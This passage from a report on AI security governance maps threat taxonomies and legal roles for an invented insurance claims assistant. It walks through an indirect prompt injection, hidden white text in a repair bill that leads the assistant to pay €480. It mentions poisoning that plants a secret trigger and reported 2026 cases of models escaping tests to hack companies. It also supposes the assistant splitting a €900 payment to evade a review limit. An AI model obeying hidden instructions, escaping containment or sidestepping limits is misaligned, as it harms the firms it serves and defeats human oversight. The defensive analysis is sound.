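A company can also become a provider without training a model. Suppose a developer outside the EU clearly forbids the distribution and use of its model in the EU, but the software firm builds the model into the claims assistant and sells the assistant to a European insurer anyway. The European Commission would treat the software firm as the model's provider.

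The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so most companies will probably follow them.

### Whether compute tracks security risk

Compute has advantages as a test. A company can estimate it before training starts, and two people given the same records should get about the same answer. It is also somewhat related to what regulators want to know, since the Commission expects a modification of this size to use a lot of new data and to change the model in ways the original developer could not reasonably foresee. Because the threshold is relative, it doesn't penalise people who work with large models, for which the same kind of change takes more compute.

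For the security of the claims assistant, it works badly.

| Change | Training compute | Over the line? | Possible effect on security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on claims letters | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ | No | May weaken the model's resistance to hidden instructions |
| The same, with letters planted by an attacker | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ | No | May teach the model to obey a secret phrase |
| Connecting the payment tool | None | No | Lets a hidden instruction move money |
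| Long extra training on a less common language | 4 × 10²⁴ | Yes | May be slight |

The change that did most to make the €480 loss possible used no training compute. Compute measures how much work went into a change, but an attacker cares about what the changed system will do and what it can reach.

The Commission has a reason for its criterion, which decides who must document a model and, for the most capable models, assess systemic risks. If every firm that fine-tuned a model had to do this, regulators would receive thousands of reports on models used for simple tasks such as sorting mail. The Commission currently expects few modifications to meet the criterion and says it may change its approach. Using the same criterion for security purposes would be a mistake. The insurer's incident records can still list the software firm as a model provider, with a note that the term has a narrower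 meaning in EU law.

### The UK code and the European standard

In January 2025 the UK government published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI. The European standard EN 304 223 builds on that code and on earlier guidelines from British and American security agencies, as the trade association techUK explains in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. ETSI, the European standards institute, first issued the requirements as a technical specification in April 2025 and adopted them as a full European standard that December.

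ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), the text of the standard, has five groups of stakeholders:

- *Developers* create or adapt an AI model or system.
- *System operators* embed or deploy a model and system in their infrastructure, or maintain it. The group includes firms that do this for others under contract.
- *Data custodians* control permissions for data and its integrity, or set the policies for its use.
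- *End-users* are the employees and consumers who use the system.
- *Affected entities* are people and technologies that don't necessarily interact with the system.

The definition of the last group is wrong. It covers those who are "not directly affected" by AI systems or by decisions based on their output. Read literally, it includes almost everyone but excludes the repairer whose payment the assistant refused.

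Anyone who adapts a model is a developer, however little compute they use, so the software firm takes on that role as soon as it fine-tunes a model. ETSI also explains that developers can be providers under the EU AI Act, and that system operators can be deployers, or providers if they make changes.

| Party | Likely role in the AI Act | Likely role in EN 304 223 |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Provider of a general-purpose model | Developer |
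| Platform company | None of the six operators | System operator, arguably |
| Cloud company | None of the six operators | None of its own |
| Software firm | Provider of the system | Developer, perhaps also system operator |
| Insurer | Deployer | System operator and data custodian |

The standard groups its requirements under 13 principles and names the parties primarily responsible for 12 of them. Developers and system operators share this responsibility for 11 principles, three of them with data custodians. Developers alone are primarily responsible for the principle on documenting data, models and prompts. The standard names no primarily responsible party for the principle on communication with end-users and affected entities, but most of that principle's provisions apply to system operators.

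Some of the provisions divide the work clearly. Developers must test a system before releasing it, and operators before deploying it. Developers must provide security updates where possible, and operators must pass them on to end-users. If developers find a threat they can't resolve, they must tell the operators, who must tell the end-users. This last rule suits prompt injection, because the weakness may remain in the model whatever anyone does. The model developer that warned of it in its documentation would have a decent defence, and the insurer would have to check what it had told its own customers.

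The provisions most relevant to the white sentence are less clear. Developers, data custodians and system operators must all check and sanitise data and inputs, depending on their access. Developers and system operators must also ensure that the system has only the permissions it needs. The software firm and the insurer could each read these rules as addressed mainly to the other. CoSAI's rule of one accountable party is meant to prevent this problem.

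ETSI documents use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. System operators must log what the system and its users do ("shall"), but analysing the logs is only recommended ("should"). An insurer that logged every fraudulent payment but never analysed the logs would still meet the requirement.

National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting ones. Estonia's, EVS, had done so by the end of 2025. Its catalogue, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), lists no EU directive or regulation linked to the standard. The standard is therefore voluntary unless a contract or another law requires it, and following it doesn't appear to count as formal evidence of compliance with Article 15. But it is available now, a year before that article applies to anyone, and the insurer could write it into its next contract.

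### Agents that left the test environment

A definition of scope can determine whether anyone has a duty. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

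The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development of models and systems before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. This exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but as MLex (2026) reported, it is unclear how the rule applies when a model escapes a supposedly contained test and affects real systems. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission to explain its interpretation.

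*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office sent both companies requests for information in October, after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reproduces the arguments both sides gave to Euronews. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape during development as putting it into service. An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Act isn't enforceable in the testing phase, but argued that it becomes enforceable when a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

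The wording favours Scannell where nobody had released the model. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of business, and an agent that breaks into a company's servers hasn't been supplied to that company in any ordinary sense. The exception for real-world testing doesn't clearly help the Commission either, because it concerns planned tests of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody planned the escapes. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market.

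The Commission has a stronger case if a model was already in use. Its guidelines count a model as placed on the market when a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others. They also treat a model as the same model from the start of its main training run, with risk assessment continuing throughout its life. The exemption would be harder to invoke if one of the Claude models was already on sale when it broke out, or if OpenAI was using its unreleased models to run its products. The case therefore depends largely on dates and internal uses that the companies know better than the regulator does.

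Formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. Fines can reach 3% of yearly sales, so companies have a strong incentive to argue that an activity is research. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses "avoision" for conduct on the line between legal avoidance and evasion. One of the paper's three tiers concerns whether a company's activities fall within the Act's scope.

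EN 304 223 has a narrower exemption, for academics who build and test systems only for research and will never deploy them. A company testing a model it plans to sell is not exempt. The standard requires it to keep development and tuning in dedicated environments, separated from everything else by technical controls. This voluntary standard covers the escapes more clearly than the law does, but nobody can be fined under it. A taxonomy should likewise start the model provider's role when training begins, since a model can attack somebody before it is released.

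Transformer reported in December 2026, in *The strongest AI bills yet*, that a proposed US law, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. On that description, Hugging Face's claim would depend on whose model attacked it and what harm it did, and much less on the date of release. The bill is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

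## Naming and sorting the threats

Once the parties know their roles, they need a list of what could go wrong. Entries are easy to collect but harder to group, because some name a method, some a flaw and some a harm. If a list mixes these, the same incident can fit in several places.

### Six ways to sort a threat

The €480 payment looks different depending on which question an analyst asks.

| Sort by | Question | Answer for the white sentence |
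|---|---|---|
| Aim | What does the attacker want? | Money |
| Method | How does the attack work? | An instruction hidden in a document |
| Knowledge and access | What must the attacker know or control? | The text of one bill |
| Life-cycle stage | When does the attack happen? | Daily use |
| Component | Which parts does it involve? | Run-time text, the fine-tuned weights, the payment tool |
| Consequence | What harm follows? | A wrongful payment |

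An engineer who designs filters needs to know an attack's method but has little use for its aim. A risk manager starts with the consequence, which determines the size of the loss. The knowledge and access an attack requires help people judge how likely it is. Anyone who can print a repair bill could try the attack in the example, but changing the base weights would require access to the model developer's computers.

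An attacker's aim is the hardest thing to record reliably, since attackers rarely explain why they act. A hidden instruction to send €1 to an unknown account may be a prank, a security researcher's experiment or a rehearsal for a larger theft.

The categories in a classification should not overlap, so that each incident has one place, and together they should cover every incident. A classification can meet both conditions and still be useless, as a single category called "AI incidents" would be. Adding an "other" category makes any list formally complete, but if 30 of the insurer's 100 incidents end up there, the remaining categories need work.

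Overlap between threat categories usually comes from sorting by two principles at once. For example, "attacks on the payment tool" and "attacks during daily use" overlap because one describes where an attack happens and the other when. An author can avoid this by sorting the main list by one principle and recording the others in separate fields.

### NIST's goals, capabilities and stages

The 2025 NIST taxonomy comes closest of the main schemes to using separate fields. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the life-cycle stage, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The first field separates predictive systems, such as a program that labels photos of storm damage, from generative ones, such as the language model in the claims assistant.

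An attacker of a generative system can have four goals:

- *Availability breakdown* stops other people from using the system.
- *Integrity violation* makes the system work towards the attacker's objective instead of its intended one.
- *Privacy compromise* extracts restricted information. NIST includes the model's own weights here, although most security specialists would call their theft a loss of confidentiality.
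- *Misuse enablement* gets round the owner's restrictions on what the system may produce.

Attackers also have four possible capabilities. They may control some of the training data, the model, or the resources that the model reads at run time, or they may only be able to send the model queries. Their knowledge ranges from white-box (everything about the system) to black-box (little or nothing), with gray-box in between. An attack takes place during training or deployment.

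In these terms, a repairer who hid the white sentence committed an integrity violation in deployment, with resource control and probably black-box knowledge. This description is more informative to the insurer than "prompt injection". An attacker with resource control does not need to log in, so stricter checks on customers' accounts would not have stopped the repairer.

Four goals, four capabilities, two stages and three levels of knowledge allow 96 combinations. Many are impossible or pointless, and the index to the taxonomy names only 13 attacks on generative systems. The index groups these attacks by goal and lists some more than once, so they take up 20 entries. Prompt injection appears under all four goals and indirect prompt injection under three. NIST repeats them deliberately because attackers can use one technique for several purposes. But an insurer that had ten indirect prompt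 injections and counted each one under all three goals would report 30.

Besides its four headings for attackers' goals, the index has a fifth for supply chain attacks, which are a route into the system. Somebody who publishes a doctored model still wants to use it to steal data or cause wrong answers, so the attack could also go under the heading for that goal.

The numbering is also inconsistent. Prompt injection keeps the same number under every goal, while model poisoning has three numbers, depending on the heading. The number ending in .027 means "misaligned outputs" in the index, but in the main text it labels integrity attacks through indirect prompt injection, which already has a number ending in .015. The white sentence could reasonably receive either number. Two other numbers, for availability attacks, appear in the text but not in the index. The error that NIST intends to fix is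 on the page where the index begins, so anyone who stores these numbers in a database can expect at least one correction.

The taxonomy deliberately excludes two large areas: failures without an attacker, such as ordinary inaccuracy, and conventional attacks on the platforms that AI systems run on. If a thief copied the payment tool's key from a badly protected server, NIST would leave that to older cybersecurity taxonomies, so the insurer would need one of those as well.

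### The attacker's route in MITRE ATLAS

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) divides an attack into steps. A *tactic* is the attacker's purpose at one step, and a *technique* is a way of achieving it. The July edition has 16 tactics, 14 of which have a counterpart in ATT&CK, MITRE's older matrix of attacks on ordinary computer networks. The other two, gaining access to an AI model and preparing an attack on it, are specific to AI.

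The white sentence used at least four techniques:

1. The author of the bill hid the text from human readers. "LLM Prompt Obfuscation" includes text in the same colour as its background.
2. The model read the text and followed it, which is the indirect form of "LLM Prompt Injection".
3. The model requested a payment, which is "AI Agent Tool Invocation". MITRE points out that agents may have tools that users can't reach directly, and the payment tool is one of these.
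4. The insurer lost €480, which belongs under "External Harms".

ATLAS therefore has no single category for the incident. This makes ATLAS awkward for annual statistics but good for planning defences, because the insurer can see four places to interrupt the attack. MITRE (2026) used ATLAS to map attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without continuous human oversight, and looked for chokepoints, the techniques attackers rely on. In the claims assistant, the request to the payment tool is an obvious chokepoint, because anyone who wants the assistant to send money has to use it, however they influence the model.

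The tactics overlap. MITRE notes that techniques for gaining higher permissions often overlap with those for staying inside a system after a restart. PromptRiskDB, an online copy of the matrix, lists tool invocation under both "Execution" and "Privilege Escalation". It lists prompt injection under "Execution", which MITRE defines as running malicious code. The white sentence was a plain-language request containing no code, so an analyst new to the tactics might well look for it under a different one.

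ATLAS also labels each technique by how much evidence there is for it. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), a technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. In the July edition, direct prompt injection is "realized" and the indirect form is "demonstrated". An insurer with a small budget could use these labels to decide what to tackle first.

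But the labels need checking. The same edition marks phishing with deepfakes (convincing fake voices or videos) as "feasible", although its description of the technique mentions extensive real campaigns and its references include a scam that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. By MITRE's definition, the label should be "realized".

The matrix had 15 tactics and 66 techniques in September 2025, and by May 2026 MITRE (2026) listed 16 tactics and 101 techniques. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that one project with companies added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, expanding the coverage of agents and language models. MITRE now publishes updates every month, which keeps the list useful but makes comparisons over time harder. An incident from the summer of 2025 may have matched no technique then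 but match one now, so the insurer would have to reclassify its old incidents before looking for a trend.

ATLAS doesn't divide the target into components, so its users have to add them. OpenClaw's threat model starts from the ATLAS tactics and lists the affected components, current safeguards and remaining risk for each threat. It separates prompt injection from "tool argument injection" under "Execution". A similar distinction for the claims assistant would separate an instruction to make an extra payment from one that changes the account number on a legitimate payment. Both lose money, but checking whether the claim is valid would catch only the first.

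### OWASP's two lists

OWASP publishes a ranked list of ten risks in applications that use language models. OWASP (2024) released the 2025 edition in November 2024, after two versions in 2023, and prompt injection is still ranked first.

The entries name different kinds of things. Prompt injection is a method, disclosure of sensitive information is a consequence, and "excessive agency" is the flaw of giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires. The case of the white sentence fits at least three entries, and each suggests a different repair. The sentence was a prompt injection, the assistant's unsupervised access to money was arguably excessive agency, and the software firm's failure to check the payment request was improper output handling.

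This overlap is tolerable because OWASP writes mainly for developers who want to know what to worry about. They benefit more from reading about and fixing all three flaws than from correctly choosing a single category.

OWASP's list has exactly ten places, so it can add new material only by dropping or broadening an entry. Between the 2023 and 2025 editions, OWASP folded insecure plug-in design, overreliance on models, model theft and denial of service against models into broader entries. Disclosure of sensitive information rose from sixth place to second. Such a change in rank does not measure how often a threat occurs, since the contents of the entries changed too.

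OWASP has published a separate top ten for agents, which includes tool misuse, abuse of identities and privileges, and unexpected code execution. Its first entry is "agent goal hijack", in which an attacker redirects what an agent is trying to do. The white sentence fits both that entry and tool misuse. "Prompt injection" in the older list refers mainly to how the text got in, and "goal hijack" to its effect on the agent. An organisation that uses both lists may count one incident twice unless it decides in advance which label goes first in its records.

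### ETSI's threat ontology

ETSI first published its AI threat ontology in 2022 and reissued it as a technical specification in 2025. An ontology records how things are related, whereas a taxonomy sorts them into categories. In ETSI's method of threat analysis, a threat agent exploits a weakness in an asset. For the claims assistant, an analyst could write that a repairer (the threat agent) used a hidden instruction (the threat) to exploit the model's inability to separate instructions from documents (the weakness), and that the insurer lost money (the asset) as a result.

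This statement avoids the argument about whether the incident was a prompt injection or an insecure plug-in, because it includes both the method and the flaw. It also takes more effort. Two analysts could correctly describe the same incident but name different weaknesses, and someone has to assign each statement to a category before it can be counted in a bar chart.

ETSI also has an unusually wide scope, covering AI as the target of an attack, as the attacker and as part of the defence. It would therefore include a fraudster who uses an image generator to fake storm damage, even if nobody tampered with the claims assistant. A scheme that covers only attacks on AI systems might omit that case, although an insurer would probably see it often.

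### Testing the Alliance's nine categories

Burke and colleagues drew up nine threat categories for the Cloud Security Alliance: model manipulation, data poisoning, sensitive data disclosure, model theft, model failure, insecure supply chain, insecure apps and plug-ins, denial of service, and loss of governance or compliance. The categories take up only about two pages, but the threat column in the AI Controls Matrix builds on them.

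Two of these are conditions that exist before any attack. The assistant's payment tool was insecure for months before the doctored bill arrived, and a company can have an insecure supply chain for years without being attacked. If the insurer counts one insecure plug-in as a threat in January and somebody exploits it in February, it isn't clear whether the total should rise.

Loss of compliance is usually a consequence of another threat. A leak of medical bills leads to an investigation, and perhaps a fine, so the incident would belong under both disclosure and compliance. Burke and colleagues have a separate list of impacts and could have put compliance there. But a company can also break a rule without any other threat. For example, the insurer's supplier might forget to make sure that customers know they are talking to a machine.

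The number of data poisoning incidents doesn't show whether anybody is attacking the training data, because the category includes honest errors. Model failure, which needs no attacker, can be hard to distinguish from denial of service, because a crashed assistant looks the same to a customer whether a disk failed or somebody flooded it with requests.

Six invented incidents show how these problems combine.

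| Incident | Categories that fit |
|---|---|
| The white sentence triggers a payment | Model manipulation, insecure apps |
| A labelling contractor's employee deliberately mislabels photographs | Data poisoning, insecure supply chain |
| A hidden instruction extracts another customer's medical bills | Model manipulation, sensitive data disclosure, probably loss of compliance |
| A broken disk takes the assistant offline | Model failure |
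| Somebody copies the fine-tuned weights from a forgotten backup | Model theft, sensitive data disclosure |
| A user persuades the assistant to give accurate instructions for making a weapon | None, read literally |

The six incidents have ten labels in total. The weights count as sensitive data because Burke and colleagues include proprietary information in that category. The last row has no label because Burke and colleagues define model manipulation as an attempt to evade detection or to produce inaccurate or misleading results, and the instructions were neither inaccurate nor misleading. Most analysts would still classify the incident as model manipulation, since it is a jailbreak. Burke and colleagues mention "abuse/misuse" as a possible addition to their impacts but have no threat category for it, whereas NIST has misuse enablement.

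The list therefore fails both tests, but it has advantages that a stricter one might lose. Its nine categories fit on a single slide, and a security manager who has never worked with AI will recognise most of them from older lists. Several also match existing teams, since procurement staff deal with suppliers, privacy staff with leaks, and operations staff with crashes.

Conditions are useful in a catalogue of controls because companies can fix them. The software firm can't stop strangers from writing dishonest bills, but it can secure the payment tool. Overlap between categories also does little harm when they serve as labels for controls. A rule that blocks payments to unfamiliar accounts can have two labels, "model manipulation" and "insecure apps", and anyone who looks under either will find it.

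Problems begin when people use the labels to count incidents. It would help to base each incident's main category on the earliest deliberate act and make any other categories secondary labels. The white sentence would then count as model manipulation, and the mislabelled photographs as data poisoning. If there was no deliberate act, the main category would be based on whatever failed first. Analysts would still disagree sometimes, but each incident would be counted only once.

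Later in 2024, OWASP stopped using plug-ins, model theft and denial of service as separate headings. All three are among the Alliance's nine. The Alliance can reasonably keep them separate, since limiting requests and encrypting weights are quite different controls, but the mismatch makes the two lists harder to compare, even though they are similar in length.

### One hidden instruction in five schemes

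Here are the labels an analyst might give the €480 payment under each scheme, and the components they point to.

| Scheme | Label | Component |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Indirect prompt injection, as an integrity violation | Text uploaded at run time |
| MITRE ATLAS | Prompt obfuscation, indirect prompt injection, agent tool invocation, external harm | No fixed component, but the steps lead from the text to the model and the payment tool |
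| OWASP | Prompt injection and excessive agency, or agent goal hijack and tool misuse in the list for agents | Text that reaches the model, then the payment tool and its permissions |
| ETSI | No single label, but a statement about a threat agent, a weakness and an asset | Whichever asset the analyst names |
| Burke and colleagues | Model manipulation, or insecure apps and plug-ins | The model, or the payment tool |

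The schemes describe what happened in fairly similar ways but differ more on where to look. The label "model manipulation" suggests that somebody altered the model, so a security team might compare the file with a clean copy. They would find nothing wrong, because the fine-tuned weights were the same before and after the payment. NIST's label draws attention to the uploaded text, where a filter for invisible characters could have helped. OWASP's "excessive agency" points to the payment tool's permissions, where a check on the account number could have stopped the payment even if the filter had failed.

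An analyst who uses only one scheme is likely to recommend the repair that its label suggests. The insurer can reduce this risk by recording in separate fields where the attack entered and where it did harm. In this case, it entered through run-time text and did harm through the payment tool. Those entries would be the same under all five schemes, so the insurer could change schemes later without investigating the incident again.

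The two fields would also stay the same if the customer had written the hidden text. However, NIST's label would change from indirect to direct, and the attacker's capability might change from resource control to query access.

### Harm without an attacker

An agent can cause harm even when nobody is attacking it. Imagine the insurer tells the claims assistant to settle every valid household claim by Friday. One customer is owed €900, and the system prompt forbids payments above €500, so the assistant sends two payments of €450. The customer gets the right amount by the deadline, but the insurer wanted a member of staff to look at large claims, and splitting the payment bypassed that check.

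The schemes treat this case differently. NIST covers only attacks and MITRE describes what adversaries do, so neither covers this case, which has no adversary. For Burke and colleagues, it is probably a model failure, although in one sense the model did its job fairly well. OWASP's "excessive agency" fits best, because that flaw can cause damage whether or not somebody has manipulated the model. The list for agents also includes "rogue agents", which depart from their intended function, but that term seems too harsh for an assistant that acted to meet a deadline.

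There are good reasons to keep such cases out of a security taxonomy. If every undesirable output counts as a threat, the security team will spend its time on spelling mistakes and bad advice. Past rates also predict misread bills better than they predict fraud, because attackers adapt to defences. And an investigator who assumes there was an attacker may waste time looking for someone who doesn't exist.

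On the other hand, many of the same controls work in both cases. A limit on the total paid per claim would have stopped the two payments of €450, and it would also stop a fraudster who hid instructions for several small payments in one bill. The cause is also often unknown at first. An insurer that notices two payments on one claim can't tell from the bank statement whether the assistant was following a hidden instruction. If the taxonomy covered only attacks, the incident would have no category until somebody had finished investigating it.

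The question is more serious for the models that left their test environments in 2026. For Hugging Face, the intrusion had all the usual features of an attack, including an outsider that got into its systems. The company had to make much the same repairs whether or not anyone at OpenAI had wanted this to happen. For OpenAI, the same event was a failure of containment. If a taxonomy requires a human attacker, the two companies can file the event under unrelated categories.

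It seems best to include harm without an attacker when a system exceeds a limit set on what it may read, change or do. The cause can go in a separate field with four values: attacker, honest mistake, the system's own choice, or unknown. Security teams could then filter out the cases they don't handle. Bad advice about a flooded kitchen would remain a safety matter because the assistant had permission to give advice.

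This rule leaves some hard cases. When the assistant reads €48.00 as €480, it pays money that the insurer doesn't owe but stays within its limit. The system prompt sets the limit as "never pay more than €500", but the software firm didn't specify whether this applied to each payment or to each claim, so it's unclear whether the two payments of €450 exceeded it. Analysts should probably record the case and correct the wording, even if they can't agree on a category.

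### Attempts to merge the schemes

None of these schemes covers everything, so some researchers have tried to combine the existing lists. They usually collect entries from many sources, decide which ones mean the same thing, and choose a principle for arranging the result. Deciding which entries mean the same thing requires the most judgement. For example, "model theft", "model extraction" and "distillation" could become one entry or three.

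*Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems* (Karagjaur, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Tartu, arranges threats by the asset they affect. Karagjaur conducted a systematic literature review, setting the search terms and inclusion criteria before reading. The review covered 45 sources, some peer-reviewed and some from outside the academic literature, and produced 13 classes of attack with 24 variants. The thesis links these attacks to assets such as training data, input data and model parameters, and adds security requirements and countermeasures. An interactive web page lets people look up threats by asset.

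This arrangement avoids one problem with the Alliance's nine categories because it keeps attacks, assets and countermeasures separate. The insurer could start from its component list and find the attacks relevant to each component. It would still have to extend the model, since the thesis covers language model systems in general and not an insurer's payment tool.

In the first of two tests of the result, Karagjaur compared the seven system assets in the threat model with the parts of a real model, Mistral Small 3.1. Six were fully represented, and the completeness score was 0.93 out of 1, which is consistent with counting the seventh as a half match (6.5 / 7 ≈ 0.93). The score shows that the parts described in the thesis mostly exist in one real system. A taxonomy is complete only if its classes cover every threat, and this test didn't check that for the 13 classes.

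The second test used 100 jailbreak prompts from a public collection. Of the applicable prompts, 78% produced harmful output without an official safety measure and 70% did with it. This confirms that one of the listed threats is real for this model and that the safety measure helped only a little. It doesn't establish whether the categories overlap, because an attack that works can still belong to two of them. To find out, someone would need to have several analysts sort the same incidents and then measure their agreement, as with the kappa scores earlier.

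A larger merged taxonomy, the *AI Risk Repository* (Slattery et al., 2024), covers AI risks in general. It contains 777 risks extracted from 43 existing taxonomies and classifies them in two ways. The first is by subject, with 7 domains and 23 subdomains ranging from privacy and security to misinformation and economic harm. The second is by cause, based on whether a human or an AI system brought about the risk, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment.

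Karagjaur's thesis and the project by Slattery and colleagues started from a similar number of sources, but the thesis ended with 13 classes and the other project has 777 entries. This is partly because Slattery and colleagues covered a wider subject, and partly because they kept the individual entries and grouped them afterwards. Readers can therefore go back to the original wording and disagree with the grouping. Karagjaur's shorter list is easier to use in a meeting, and readers can check it against the data extracted from the sources, which is in a long appendix to the thesis.

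The causal classification is useful for the insurer's problem with agents. It records who caused a risk separately from whether it was intentional, so the same database can hold a hidden instruction in a bill and a claim split into two payments without labelling the second an attack. One weakness is that "intentional" is fairly clear for a fraudster but much less clear for an assistant that split €900 into two payments to meet a deadline.

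## Assigning each threat to an accountable actor

An insurer can't tell which company to call from a list of threats alone, even a complete one. The list must also name a company for each threat, and that company must have agreed to be listed.

### From a threat to a contract

The insurer can get from a threat to an agreed owner in five steps.

1. *Place the threat on a component.* The white sentence entered through run-time text and did harm through the payment tool, so it needs an entry under each.
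2. *Name one accountable party for each entry.* This should be a company that can change the component, or that can require another company to change it.
3. *Name the parties who do the work.* The software firm might answer for the checks on uploads while the platform company runs one of those checks at its gateway.
4. *State the evidence that each party must show.* "We filter uploads" is a claim. The results of a test with 300 doctored bills are evidence.
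5. *Write the result into contracts.* The platform company has no duty to follow a table that exists only in the insurer's files.

The insurer can start by naming one accountable party per component and make exceptions where a threat clearly needs a different one. This is easier than naming a party for each of the 108 combinations of component and threat category, which would be a lot to negotiate with four suppliers.

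It also helps to name who verifies each control and who has the authority to accept a risk. CoSAI asks for both in a sample exercise on mapping risks to owners. The company that wrote a filter shouldn't be the only one to test it. No filter will catch every doctored bill, so someone at the insurer has to decide how many missed bills are acceptable.

### Ownership in the AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance assigns owners to controls in a spreadsheet that also labels each control with the threats it counters. A company can therefore filter for a threat such as data poisoning and see who owns the controls against it. According to Catteddu, the ownership entries cover four layers (the operation of generative AI, the model, orchestrated services, and applications) and divide duties among four kinds of provider. Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix*, a newsletter's review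 of the first edition, describes the entries as typical assignments. Some controls belong to the model provider, some to the AI customer, and others to several owners.

A typical assignment can be wrong for a particular company. The software firm is an application provider that also fine-tunes a model, so it needs some controls that normally belong to model providers. Controls STA-02 to STA-07 therefore require each organisation to work out its own division of duties under the Shared Security Responsibility Model (SSRM). The Cloud Security Alliance specifies these six controls as a sequence.

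| Control | Requirement | What the software firm might do |
|---|---|---|
| STA-02 | Have a policy for applying the SSRM | Decide who approves changes to the division of duties |
| STA-03 | Apply the SSRM throughout the supply chain | Agree a division with the platform company as well as the insurer |
| STA-04 | Give customers guidance on it | Tell the insurer which controls it must operate itself |
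| STA-05 | Delineate the ownership and applicability of every control in the catalogue | Put a name, or "not applicable", beside each control |
| STA-06 | Review and validate the documents | Check that last year's division still matches the product |
| STA-07 | Operate and assess its own portion | Run its upload filter and test it |

STA-05 is the most demanding of these. If all five companies went through the 247 controls, they would make 1,235 decisions. Most would be quick, but the companies would cover controls that nobody would have raised in a meeting. They would also have to make a decision about AIS-15, which Bregkou identifies as the catalogue's control on prompt injection. If each company listed only the controls it was happy to own, AIS-15 might be left off every list.

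However, STA-05 refers to "shared ownership" and doesn't limit the number of owners. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementing CCM* (2025), a guide to the older cloud catalogue, distinguishes two arrangements that "shared" can cover. The provider and the customer perform *joint* controls together, while each must perform *independent* controls separately. Security training for staff would be independent, since the software firm and the insurer each train their own people and can each answer for the result. An investigation that needs both companies' records would be joint, and someone has to lead it. If a matrix cell contains only the word "shared", the reader can't tell which arrangement applies.

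The Cloud Security Alliance isn't consistent about accountability either. In its definitions of the five actors, only the application provider is "responsible and accountable" for controls. Cloud providers, orchestrated service providers and AI customers are just "responsible", and the definition of a model provider uses neither word. This is probably an accident of drafting. The Alliance's *AI Organizational Responsibilities* does separate the terms, using the RACI model to define roles in data protection, model security and vulnerability management.

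A company also needs to name internal owners. For AI customers, the Cloud Security Alliance guidance on STA-05 suggests one owner for vendor risk, one for regulatory compliance and one for "business integration", which includes keeping the system within the company's risk tolerance. At the insurer, the business integration owner would presumably answer for the decision to pay small claims without staff approval. A finished matrix should list a job title beside each company's name so that people know whom to contact in an emergency.

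### One accountable party per component

CoSAI has a stricter rule that each component must have exactly one accountable party. In its main responsibility tables, all 12 components across the information, application and platform layers meet this rule.

| Accountable party | Components |
|---|---|
| Model provider | Content filtering; model safety and security systems; model accountability and auditability; fine-tuning and customisation |
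| Cloud or platform provider | Computing infrastructure |
| Agentic provider | None |
| Application developer | Application design; plug-ins and data connections; application safety systems; integration security |
| End user or organisation | User training; usage policy; identity and access management |

A smaller table covers employees' use of outside AI tools, such as public chatbots. In it, the employer is accountable for four of the five items, including detecting unapproved tools.

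Some of these assignments are hard to apply to the claims assistant. For content filtering, CoSAI makes the model provider accountable and the organisation that uses the system responsible. The model developer would then be accountable for the insurer's work, although the two have no contract. That may suit safeguards built into a model, but not a filter that the software firm installs on an upload form. The assignment works better for fine-tuning, where CoSAI makes the model provider accountable and the application developer responsible. The software firm fills both roles if anyone who changes the weights counts as the model provider for the new version.

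In its announcement of the framework, CoSAI instead promises exactly one *responsible* party for each component. The responsible and accountable parties are different for an application's safety systems, so someone who read only the announcement could pick the wrong company.

#### Four parties to one attack

CoSAI demonstrates the rule with the chatbot that leaks personal data after a prompt injection. It divides accountability as follows:

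- The model provider answers for the base model's susceptibility to prompt injection and for documenting known weaknesses.
- The cloud or platform provider answers for protections in the infrastructure, such as isolation between customers, that limit how far the damage spreads.
- The application developer answers for guardrails, checks on input and limits on the data the chatbot can reach.
- The organisation that deployed the chatbot answers for classifying its data, deciding which data the chatbot may use and having procedures for incidents.

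Each job has one accountable party, but four parties were accountable for jobs involved in the attack. CoSAI wants investigators to ask which layer's controls failed and who must repair each one, rather than whose fault the incident was. For the €480 payment, the platform company could show that its isolation held, and the model developer could show the warning in its documentation. The software firm could show no checks on uploads or payments, and the insurer would have to explain why it let the assistant send money to any account at all.

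The model provider's accountability is the most awkward to define, because no developer can yet remove a language model's susceptibility to hidden instructions. The provider can be accountable for testing each version, publishing the results and telling customers when a new attack works, but not for guaranteeing that attacks will fail.

#### Who answers for each kind of prompt

CoSAI also has a table showing who is responsible for seven kinds of prompt under three ways of renting the technology. On a rented platform, the customer is responsible for user input and the system prompt. An agentic provider is responsible for the prompts that plan an agent's work, call its tools and coordinate its steps, and the model provider is responsible for built-in safety prompts. The cell for retrieved documents is marked "Shared" and is the only one of the 21 without a single owner.

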